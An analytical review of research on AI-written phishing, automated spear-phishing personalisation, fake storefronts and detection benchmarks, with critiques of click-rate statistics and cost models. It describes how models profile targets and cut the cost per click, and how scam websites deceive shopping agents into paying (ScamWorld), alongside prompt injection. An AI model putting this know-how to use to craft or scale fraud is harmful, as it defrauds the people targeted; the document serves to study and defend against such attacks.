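# AI-generated phishing, fake storefronts and persuasive content: how fast attackers are improving and whether AI agents can keep up

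## How online deception works and how its success is measured

Online fraud uses messages, websites or conversations to trick people out of money, passwords or other valuable information. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which a message or page impersonates someone the recipient trusts to get a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient using facts about them. A fake storefront is an online shop that steals card details, or takes payment and sends nothing or something worthless. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, give two official American totals for 2025. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission, up from $12 billion a year earlier, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $20.9 billion. Adding the two could count some victims twice, since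 a person can complain to both, and would miss the many who complain to neither.

Large language models ("models" for short) are AI systems trained on text that can write, converse, code and, with tools, act. A fraudster can use one to write a phishing email, and the recipient can use one to check it. Counting these uses does little to show whether models help deceivers or detectors more. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams, but one scam script can be sent to thousands of people, while one check usually protects only the person who asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open which side gains more in cyberattacks generally, but notes that defenders in critical sectors need proof that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers do not.

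Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, turned the question into a small calculation. An attacker sends N phishing emails to one organisation and wants at least one click without a single alert. If k is the click rate and a is the chance that software or a member of staff reports any given email, the probability of success is

(1 − (1 − k)ᴺ) × (1 − a)ᴺ.

Every extra email adds a chance of a click and a chance of discovery, so there is a best number to send. With ordinary human-written emails and a click rate of 3%, that number is 26 and the attacker succeeds 28% of the time. If AI raises the click rate to 30%, the level of carefully tailored emails, nine messages are enough and success jumps to 84%. If detection software then improves from catching 1% of the emails to catching 25%, success drops back to 28%. (The 84% holds only if staff report 0.5% of the AI-written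 emails. With the 1.5% printed beside it, the same formula gives about 77%.)

The tie is exact only because of the chosen inputs, including the 25%, which nobody had measured. Satyam and colleagues modelled a different contest, in which defenders run AI systems that pose as victims to get scammers to reveal the bank accounts they use. In that model, which also uses assumed parameters, the defender comes out ahead when both sides improve at the same pace. Both results depend on click rates, alert rates and rates of improvement that researchers can only measure through experiments.

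### The four stages of a fraud

Most online frauds have four stages: choosing and researching a target, sending the first message, building belief through a website or conversation, and getting the victim to pay or disclose information.

Scammers rarely choose targets at random. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam that often approached American men in their forties who worked in medical professions, by replying to their posts about golf. A model can research named individuals for this purpose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an AI tool searched public sources for facts about each participant and returned accurate, useful information in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person.

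Deceptive messages tend to share the same structure. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into an invented pretext (a suspended account), a requested action (verify it), pressure to comply (within 30 minutes) and something to act on, usually a link. An AI model can write all of the text in most languages. OpenAI found that most of scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were simple tasks of this kind, especially translation. Clumsy grammar is therefore a less useful warning sign than it once was.

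If the target responds, the scam continues on a website or in a conversation. Models can write a page's code and text, and scammers have also used them to write biographies for fictitious investment experts and then continue chats in those characters' voices. Criminal organisations put most of their labour into the conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, which cultivate a relationship for weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment platform. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust by text.

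The last stage has resisted automation most. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees said that senior specialists take over once money is at stake, because a mistake there can waste weeks of preparation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that one Cambodian network asked victims at this point for deposits to unlock rewards, activation fees, and fines for offences they had not committed. Because victims make such payments themselves, the bank sees the right password on the right device and has little reason to intervene. Victims also seldom get the money back. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed 12% of such claims in 2023. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) notes that "few programs output cash", and the thief still has to move the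 money, usually through the accounts of intermediaries called mules.

### People and agents as victims

Scams can deceive AI agents as well as people. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, to carry out tasks for a user, and people now use agents to shop and handle email. If a scam deceives an agent, the user can lose money without ever seeing the page.

An AI agent can fall for a scam while following its instructions perfectly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary errands. In one, the user wants to book a rental, and the site asks for a $150 deposit to a private individual and states that the deposit will not count toward the rent. Paying is the next step in the booking, so an agent that simply follows the steps will pay. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker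 hides instructions in a page to pull the agent away from its task. Here, the user's goal and the fraudster's goal require the same click. The only defence is for the agent to notice that the user would not have accepted the terms, but some agents notice and pay anyway.

Evidence about how people are deceived does not carry over to AI agents, or the reverse. A romance scam exploits a person's loneliness over several weeks, and an agent booking a holiday flat has no obvious equivalent weakness. People also vary widely in how easily they are deceived, whereas many users may run agents on the same model, so a deception that works on one of those agents has a fair chance of working on the rest.

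### What the measures count

The click rate is the share of recipients who press the link in a test email. It is easy to record, but a click does not always lead to a loss. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 test emails that a university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. In campaigns that also recorded whether people submitted login details, the submission rate was 2.99%. The two rates cover different sets of campaigns, so their ratio is not the share of clickers who gave up a password. People who don't click haven't necessarily recognised the email as a phishing attempt, because they may not have opened it. Where the platform tracked opens, it registered one for only 35% of messages. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), another large field study, did not record opens or, for data-protection reasons,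 whether employees entered valid passwords.

The compliance rate is the share of cases in which the target does what the deceiver asks. This is closer to measuring harm, but researchers can only ask participants to do something harmless. Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. Compliance was 46% for the AI and 18% for the human, but there were only 22 participants, so these rates represent roughly ten people and four. Installing an app at a friend's suggestion is also very different from wiring one's savings to a stranger.

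For agents on scam websites, the corresponding measure is the deception rate, the share of sites on which the agent takes the harmful final action, such as paying. Wu and colleagues count the action regardless of what the agent says about it afterwards. The rate does not reflect the size of the loss, so an $8 activation fee counts the same as the $150 deposit. It also covers only frauds that an attentive visitor could spot, because every site in ScamWorld displays a warning sign before the final step. The researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites. The test excludes shops that show no warning sign but never deliver.

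The detection rate is the share of deceptive items that the target flags or safely declines, but benchmarks define detection differently enough that comparing their rates is risky. AgentPhishing (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), which tests email agents, counts a detection whenever the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from a phishing email. ScamWorld requires that the agent stop and also warn the user, so an agent that silently ignores a scam would succeed on AgentPhishing but fail on ScamWorld. In AgentPhishing, detection and compliance also do not add up to 100%, because an agent can send a harmless reply to a phishing email, which counts as neither.

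A detection rate should be reported with the number of false alarms, meaning legitimate messages or sites wrongly treated as fraudulent, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. *Beyond Detection* (2026) had five models monitor live chats, 240 of them scams and 60 legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of the scams and one legitimate chat. Llama3.1-8B wrongly intervened in 19 of the 60 legitimate chats.

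Even one false alarm in 60 may be too many, because fraud is rare in ordinary traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 interactions, 1,000 of them attacks. A defence that stops 900 of the attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate interactions alone will also block 990 legitimate ones, so only 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If attacks are ten times rarer, its false-alarm rate must also fall tenfold to keep that percentage about the same. Similarly, if one chat in a hundred were a scam, Claude Sonnet's results would make about 37% of its interventions correct, though a rate based on a single error in 60 is unreliable.

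Even before language models, phishing was so rare among emails that most of a detector's alerts could be false even if it seldom flagged a legitimate email. The detector in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), built to catch phishing sent from colleagues' hijacked accounts, found 91% of incidents and raised a false alarm on 0.00038% of emails, but only 23.1% of its alerts were real. Test sets tend to hide this problem because they contain a larger share of phishing. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), phishing pages made up 46% of the main test set, and every detector lost precision when the share fell to between 5% and 0.05%.

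Persuasion research uses another measure, attitude change. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, typically from 0 to 100, and researchers report the change in the average rating, in percentage points (pp), compared with a starting point or a control group. A move from 40 to 50 is 10 pp. This measure shows that a message shifted opinions, but not whether the shift lasts or whether anyone would act on it, especially by paying.

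### What makes a campaign pay

None of these measures includes what the attempt cost the attacker. Suppose a fraudster makes N attempts. Each costs c, succeeds with probability p, and brings in V if it succeeds. The expected return of the campaign is

N(pV − c).

This is a compact form of an expression in Herley's paper. He splits a population of N people into a fraction d of viable targets, each worth a net gain G, and the remainder, on whom the attacker loses the cost C. Attacking everyone returns N(dG − (1 − d)C), which rearranges to N(d(G + C) − C). Replacing d with p, the gross takings G + C with V, and C with c gives N(pV − c). The campaign makes money only if p is greater than c/V. In Herley's example, if 1% of people are viable targets, the net gain from each must exceed 99 times the cost of an attempt.

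AI could therefore help a fraudster by raising p, lowering c, or bringing more targets within reach, which raises N. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. An invented example, in which V is always $500, shows how much their effects differ.

| Campaign | N | p | c | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 10,000 | 0.1% | $2.00 | −$15,000 |
| More convincing, same cost | 10,000 | 0.5% | $2.00 | +$5,000 |
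| Cheaper, no more convincing | 10,000 | 0.1% | $0.10 | +$4,000 |
| Cheaper, and sent to ten times as many | 100,000 | 0.1% | $0.10 | +$40,000 |

The emails in the third row fool the same number of people as those in the first, but the campaign now makes a profit instead of a loss. An experiment that compared only success rates would show no change. Cost also affects how many people are worth targeting. If each attempt costs $2 and 0.1% succeed, an attacker profits only from targets worth more than $2,000. At ten cents an attempt, that threshold falls to $100. Lohn and Jackson expected a similar effect among organisations. Those that attackers already pursue might notice little difference, while those too obscure to have attracted careful phishing could start to receive it.

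The formula treats attempts as independent, but inside a single organisation one reported email can expose all the others. It also combines all the attacker's spending into c, although costs differ greatly between stages. Generating a personalised email already costs only $0.002 to $0.004, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), but the conversation that follows can take weeks. Herley used this to explain why emails about West African fortunes are so implausible: they put off everyone except the most credulous, which spares the scammer long exchanges with people who will never pay. For such a scammer, a low response rate is an advantage. A more believable opening starts to make sense if a model can hold the conversation for less money than a person, but Gressel and colleagues' insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to models.

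The chance that a click leads to payment is the hardest quantity to estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* calculates how many people an attacker would have to target to recover $16,120, the assumed cost of building an automated phishing tool. It assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and values the attacker's time at an average Russian wage. There were no credible figures for how often clicks lead to payment, so the study used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing. The attacker would break even after 2,859 targets at the highest rate (7.9%), 10,213 at the median (2.35%) and 54,123 at the lowest (0.6%). All three results probably understate the number of targets needed, because the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

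## AI-written phishing emails compared with those of human experts

The simplest way to test whether AI raises a fraudster's chance of success is to send people AI-written and human-written emails and count the clicks. Companies and academics have done so since 2023. Emails by human specialists got more clicks in the first tests, but by 2025 AI-written emails got as many or slightly more. However, the recipients, the AI tools and the human-written emails used for comparison all changed between tests, and much of the gap narrowed because the human-written emails got fewer clicks.

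### The first tests, in 2023

X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks organisations to test their defences, compared two phishing emails at a healthcare company in 2023. ChatGPT produced one in five minutes from five prompts. The team's specialists wrote the other, a job that usually takes them about 16 hours. SecurityWeek reported that 800 employees received each version. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated phishing emails are closing in on human effectiveness, IBM study reveals*, 14% clicked on the human email and 11% on the AI one, and employees reported the AI email as suspicious more often.

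With 800 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-percentage-point gap runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so chance could just about explain it. The bigger problem is that the test compared only one email from each side, which a larger sample would not have fixed. A better subject line on either email might have changed the order. IBM's specialists had also researched the company and built their email around a real staff programme, while ChatGPT worked from the general concerns of healthcare employees, so the human lead may reflect research as much as writing. Two other organisations had agreed to take part but withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many staff to click.

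Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees by sending them simulated phishing, ran a broader test the same year. It used four pairs of emails and 53,127 recipients in more than 100 countries, Security Magazine reported. The human-written emails had a click rate of 4.2%, compared with 2.9% for ChatGPT's.

Human experts had their largest lead over AI in a university trial that summer. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent each of 112 participants one of four emails offering a Starbucks gift card. The first, for the control group, was an existing phishing email. GPT-4 wrote the second from a one-sentence request. The researchers wrote the third using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive emails credible and relevant, and used the same rules to improve a GPT-4 email for the fourth.

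| Email | Click rate, all participants | Click rate, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human, using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The results are in two columns because only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up survey. The second column leaves out those who neither clicked nor answered the survey, assuming that they rarely check their email. This removes almost half the group for the combined version, so its place in the ranking is very uncertain. The human email's lead over GPT-4's is large in both columns.

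That lead was partly due to presentation, since the human version included a logo and the name of the recipient's university, and GPT-4's included neither. The study's design also raised click rates, regardless of who wrote the email. Participants had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists in return for a $5 gift card, and the researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then received an email about a gift card, with a footer explaining that it came from a research study, so they had fairly good reason to click. Anyone who didn't click received the same email again three days later.

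### The 101-person trial

Several of the same researchers ran a second trial with 2024 models. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported the results that year in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which is the source of the profiling accuracy and break-even figures given earlier. The final version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, appeared in a journal in 2026.

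As before, the team recruited participants through campus flyers and university mailing lists and offered them $5. Participants gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The team did not tell them that the emails would be phishing or that it would track clicks. It assigned them at random to four groups. The control group received a lightly edited spam email about a research workshop. The expert group received an invitation to join a research project. For the two AI groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each person an email based on a profile compiled by the search tool described earlier. In one of those groups, researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email was sent.

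| Group | People | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% |

(The paper gives the count for the expert group. The others follow from its percentages.)

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the AI emails performed "on par" with those of human experts, but the trial is too small to show that. With about 25 people in a group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 34% to 74%. For the difference between the expert and fully automated groups, it runs from 28 pp in the experts' favour to 27 pp in the AI's. The team had calculated that 100 to 125 participants would be enough, but they assumed a large effect. The gap between the automated emails and the control email is that large (42 pp, with an interval from about 20 to 65), and the trial clearly establishes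 it. Showing that two kinds of email work about equally well takes far more people. Even an 80% chance of detecting a 10 pp gap would require about 390 people in each group.

The expert benchmark was also weaker than it sounds. The researchers themselves acted as the experts and wrote a single email for the whole group, broad enough to interest students and academics in any field. The trial therefore compared one well-aimed general email with dozens of individually researched ones. A specialist who researched each target might have done better. The researchers did this by hand for four people, but only to measure how long it took, which was about 34 minutes per person.

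A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the rest of the text, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 people who received the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%. Counting only those 13 would change the result to 54% for the AI emails against 38% for the expert ones, though the difference may well be chance in groups this small.

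Participants found the presentation of the AI and expert emails equally trustworthy, but about 40% of those in the AI groups said that personal details had increased their trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the AI emails they reviewed, usually by a word or a few words, and the group with human editing produced the same number of clicks as the group without it.

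The click rate among ordinary recipients would probably be lower than 54%. The participants were expecting emails based on information they had supplied, and people at universities often receive genuine invitations to collaborate. The researchers had expected less than 5% of recipients to click the control email, but 12% did, and whatever raised that rate probably raised the others too.

Among all participants, the click rate for AI emails rose from 30% in the GPT-4 trial to 54% in the second trial, while the rate for expert emails fell from 69% to 54%. More than a third of the narrowing therefore came from the drop in the expert rate. The AI in the second trial also had a profile of each recipient, which GPT-4 had lacked, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the AI's gain came from better writing and how much from better information.

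### The same emails as a test of detectors

Both trials also tested whether models could recognise the phishing emails. The first used only 20 emails, four of them written by GPT-4. An early version of Claude identified one of those four as malicious when the researchers asked what the email's intent was, but flagged all four when they asked how likely the email was to be suspicious. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was less stable. Its estimate often rose by 10 to 20 points when the researchers repeated the question, until it rated even legitimate emails as 100% likely to be suspicious.

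For the second trial, Heiding and colleagues used 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Each model rated how suspicious every email was from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from the trial, although 28 of their recipients had clicked. GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, flagged 15% of those 51 and raised two false alarms.

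However, Claude's 97.25% detection rate comes from a narrow test. The researchers' own tool had generated 301 of the 363 phishing emails, 250 of them for invented recipients, so Claude was mostly catching variations on one method. All ten of its misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from databases and inboxes. Claude also frequently cited the sender's details as suspicious, and the researchers had sent the trial's emails from domains they bought for it. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would not contain that clue.

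Eighteen legitimate emails are also too few to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate email would still classify all 18 correctly about one time in twenty. According to the paper's summary, asking models to look for suspicious signs did not increase false alarms, but according to its results section, Mistral's model raised many false alarms when asked this way.

The paper also estimates whether screening would pay for itself. Checking 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. Using the $136 loss and the lowest conversion rate (0.6%) from the break-even calculation, the paper finds that Claude Opus is worth using once phishing exceeds 1.12% of all email. But the paper's formula gives that number only if recipients click on every phishing email. With the trial's 54% click rate, the threshold is about 2.1%, twice the paper's estimate of the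 share of email that is phishing. At the highest conversion rate (7.9%), the corrected threshold falls to about 0.16%, well below that share, so screening easily pays for itself.

### Hoxhunt's series, 2023 to 2025

Hoxhunt continued to compare AI with its red team, the specialists who write its simulated attacks, using far larger samples than any of the academic trials. After 2023 it replaced single ChatGPT prompts with an AI agent that received details such as the recipient's role and country, and kept refining it. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports two rounds with this agent, each with 70,000 AI-generated emails.

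| Round | Human click rate | AI click rate | AI relative to humans, as published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% | −31% | −1.3 pp |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% | −10% | −0.2 pp |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% | +24% | +0.53 pp |

The 24% advantage amounts to about five extra clicks per thousand emails. That would be valuable to a criminal sending millions of emails, who would get 24% more clicks at no extra cost, but an employer would see the risk rise only from about 2% to about 3%.

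Hoxhunt's headline figure, a 55% improvement in AI's performance since 2023, is harder to defend. It is the difference between AI's performance relative to the human red team in 2023 (−31%) and in 2025 (+24%), and no click rate rose by that much. The AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, and Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the human rate had almost halved. Every recipient used Hoxhunt's training platform, so the human rate may have fallen because they had got better at recognising the red team's emails.

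Hoxhunt considers the relative figures more informative than the absolute ones because its method changed after 2023. Comparing two writers in the same round helps cancel out changes in the recipients, but it doesn't correct for the change from a single prompt to a custom-built agent. The last two rounds make a cleaner comparison. Over about four months, the human rate barely changed while the AI's rose by roughly a third. In November 2024 the agent did better than the red team only against inexperienced users, but by March 2025 it matched or beat the red team at every level of training.

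With 70,000 emails per round, random error in the AI's click rate is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the study's design leaves more room for doubt. One of the agent's two tasks was to improve attacks that people had already written, and Hoxhunt does not separate those from the emails the agent wrote from scratch, so some of the AI's success may be due to the human red team. The company also does not describe random assignment or give the number of human-written emails in the later rounds. It has a commercial interest in the result as well. On the page announcing it, Hoxhunt advertises the same agent as a product and urges organisations to replace conventional security training with the kind it sells.

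### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

In its annual Digital Defense Report in October 2025, Microsoft said that AI-automated phishing emails had a click rate of 54%, "compared to 12% for standard attempts", as quoted in PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*. Microsoft also said that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, according to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*.

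Microsoft almost certainly took the figures 54%, 12% and "up to 50 times" from the 2024 preprint of the 101-person trial, which contains exactly the same numbers, so they should not count as a second piece of evidence. They could easily be mistaken for Microsoft's own measurements, because Microsoft (2025) states in the same report that it screens five billion emails a day, and Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) presents the report as an account of trends from July 2024 to June 2025.

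The "standard attempts" would then be one spam email, which the researchers had edited until it passed email filters, and the 12% would be three people out of 26. The AI's advantage would have been 3.5 times instead of 4.5 if one more person had clicked, and seven times if one fewer had.

Microsoft's comparison also leaves out the human experts, whose score was 54% too. Without them, a difference between careful and careless phishing looks like a difference between AI and people. PC Gamer then claimed in a headline that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times more often than for "human ones".

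### Ratings of realism and suspicion

Two studies from 2026 asked people to judge AI-written spear phishing without sending it to their inboxes. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* showed 70 participants screenshots of three phishing emails and two genuine ones. Half saw phishing emails that five models had written from people's public Instagram posts, and the other half saw real phishing emails from an industry database. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the AI emails scored 2.75 and those from the database 4.44. The first group also found the AI emails less suspicious than the genuine ones, which scored 3.11.

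The real phishing emails were a weak benchmark. They were not necessarily written by experts, and an email enters such a database only after somebody has recognised and reported it, so the most convincing ones are likely to be missing. The genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, the defunct energy company, and a stranger's office correspondence can easily look odd out of context. The participants were not the people the AI emails targeted, so they could see that an email contained personal details but could not tell whether those details were right.

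Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, dealt with that last problem by using details from the participants' own lives. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who supplied their job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, at four levels of personal detail. From the lowest level to the highest, the emails' average rating for how convincing they were rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of cases in which participants said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The study included no human-written emails, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o did better or worse than an expert.

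Ratings like these are weaker evidence than clicks. Raters have nothing to lose and read each email carefully because that is their task, whereas someone at work may deal with an email in seconds or never open it. Francia and colleagues told participants in advance that the emails were simulated phishing, yet participants still said they would open the link in 37% of cases. That is three times the click rate in the large university programme described earlier and more than ten times Hoxhunt's, so it is a poor forecast of behaviour. Francia and colleagues do not present it as one, and they point to a field experiment with about 7,700 recipients as the closest test of real clicks.

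A survey can, however, collect reasons from people who would never explain why they ignored an email. Participants mentioned personal details in 61% of their explanations of why an email was convincing and in 31% of their explanations of why one was unconvincing. Accurate details helped, but wrong or vague ones made recipients doubt the email. One email told its recipient to bring lesson plans, and the recipient replied, "I don't do lesson plans". These errors occurred even though participants had supplied the facts themselves. An attacker who has to find those facts online will get more of them wrong.

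## Automated personalisation at scale and what it costs

Spear phishing works better than ordinary phishing, but someone has to research each recipient, so criminals have used it sparingly. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. An attacker who can leave the research and writing to a model no longer has to use it so sparingly.

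By 2023 it was clear that AI could write personalised phishing emails cheaply. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to write a separate email to each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages, for a fraction of a cent per email. He estimated that Anthropic's best model at the time could produce 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours. A few years earlier, an attacker would have needed specialist skills just to automate basic phishing tweets. But Hazell never sent his emails, so he could not measure whether anyone would click. Emails to most other people may also be harder to personalise, because few people are as well documented as a Member of Parliament.

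### The experiment at Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Starting from only an email address, their system searched for public information about the owner, condensed the results into a short profile and wrote a message to match. It used small open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision because their parameters are public. The models ran on a single graphics card, and the newest came out in early 2025, so they are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

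The search found information about 4,010 employees, just over half. Of these, 3,310 received an automated personalised email. Another 100, chosen at random, received one that a senior researcher with phishing expertise had written by hand, using the same information available to the models. The remaining 600 and the 3,731 employees about whom the search had found nothing each received one of two generic emails. One was a hand-written password-reset notice, modelled on the university's earlier training emails. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey.

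| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% click rate for the automated emails is a share of the emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, their click rate was 10.4%.

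Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate. That estimate is too high, because the personalised and generic emails mostly went to different kinds of people. About 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to employees with no public information, who may use their email less. The fair comparison is with the 600 people who could have received a personalised email but got a generic one by chance. They clicked on 32 of the 547 emails that arrived, or 5.9%. Compared with that rate, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.5.

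Even the 1.8 may not be due to personal details alone. The personalised emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. The subject of an email can matter a great deal. In the 101-person trial described earlier, 54% of one group clicked on an invitation to a research project that was identical for everyone in the group. Braunschweig's own training emails in 2024 were generic password notices, and their click rates were 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff. An impersonal conference invitation might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

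Only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a survey afterwards. Respondents who had received an automated personalised email reported feeling little pressure to click. If that holds more widely, training people to look for urgent demands will not protect them well against this kind of email, but 19 responses are too few to tell.

### Why people with more public information clicked less

The researchers divided the employees they had information about into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the models produced. The people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as everyone else, although the researchers had expected longer profiles to yield more convincing emails.

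| Profile | Click rate, personalised by AI | Click rate, generic (both emails combined) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The obvious explanation is that people with a large public presence are more careful. The right-hand column, which combines the counts for the two generic emails, gives little support to it: people with long profiles clicked on generic emails as often as people with short ones. What they lacked was the extra susceptibility to personalised emails. Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for the short and medium groups and added less than one percentage point for the long one. (With only 183 generic emails delivered to that group, the true gain could be a few points higher.)

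Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models paraphrasing and going off topic when they had a lot of material. With little material, the models stayed close to the wording of their sources and the emails stuck to a few known facts. In 70% of the emails based on long profiles, the most frequent words had almost no overlap with those of the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

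These differences are small, given that they are meant to explain a halving of the click rate. The medium group also fits the theory poorly, because its profiles departed from their sources almost as much as the long ones did, yet its members clicked about as often as the short group. In the study, the share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the rest. But 17% of a long profile is more text than 18% of a short one, so the best-documented people may well have received emails with more personal material.

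Mistakes could explain the pattern better than vagueness. The models sometimes merged people with similar names. Each added fact is another chance for an error, and Francia and colleagues found that errors can give an email away. Vague emails also did badly. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, personalisation was weak in seven of the ten AI-written emails that readers found most suspicious, but in only two of the ten they found least suspicious. Nobody checked how accurate the Braunschweig emails were, so this explanation is untested.

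Experience may also explain the result, since prominent academics receive many genuine invitations and may be quick to spot a false one. This would not affect how they respond to a password notice. Experience would be the likelier cause if the hand-written emails also failed with this group, whereas the models would be at fault if those emails succeeded. The study does not break down those 24 clicks by profile length, and there would be too few to tell anyway.

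The cause matters for defence. Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations publish fewer unnecessary personal details, but in their data the people with short profiles were the easiest to deceive. Shortening a long public profile might therefore achieve nothing, and a university can hardly remove its staff from the web. If the small models were the problem, a stronger model might make good use of long profiles, and the people who have them would lose their apparent safety.

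### The price of a click

The system took about 50 hours to prepare 4,010 personalised emails. The researchers spent $20 on searches and estimated the cost of renting the graphics card at about $100. That comes to just under $0.03 and about 45 seconds per email. Heiding and colleagues, who used commercial models, estimated their AI costs at about $0.04 per email. Both figures are at least as high as Hazell's from 2023, but they include finding the information as well as writing the email. At this level, a further fall in cost would barely matter.

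The researcher who wrote by hand had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write, so 100 emails took nearly 12 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is $233, or about $10 for each of the 24 clicks, compared with about $0.30 per click for the automated emails. The gap depends heavily on the wage. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as a global average, the manual emails would cost about $1.10 per click.

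Which method earns the attacker more depends on what a click is worth as well as what it costs, because the hand-written emails got more than twice as many clicks from the same number of people. The table uses the earlier formula for a campaign's return to calculate the return per email sent, at the $20 wage. The first three click values multiply the $136 that Heiding and colleagues assume for a successful fraud by their low, middle and high guesses of how often a click leads to one. The $100 value is an invented example of a richer target.

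| Average value of a click | Return per hand-written email | Return per automated email |
|---|---|---|
| $0.82 | −$2.14 | +$0.05 |
| $3.20 | −$1.57 | +$0.29 |
| $10.74 | +$0.25 | +$1.04 |
| $100.00 | +$21.67 | +$9.94 |

The automated email is more profitable when a click is worth less than about $16. Above that, the human's higher click rate more than covers the wage. Executives and finance departments would therefore still be worth targeting manually, and the new risk falls mainly on people who were previously unprofitable to research, as Hazell predicted in 2023.

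Automated personalisation also looks worth its cost compared with sending everyone the same message. In the fair comparison above, it gained about 4.5 extra clicks per hundred emails for $3, or about 66 cents per extra click, which is still less than the lowest click value in the table.

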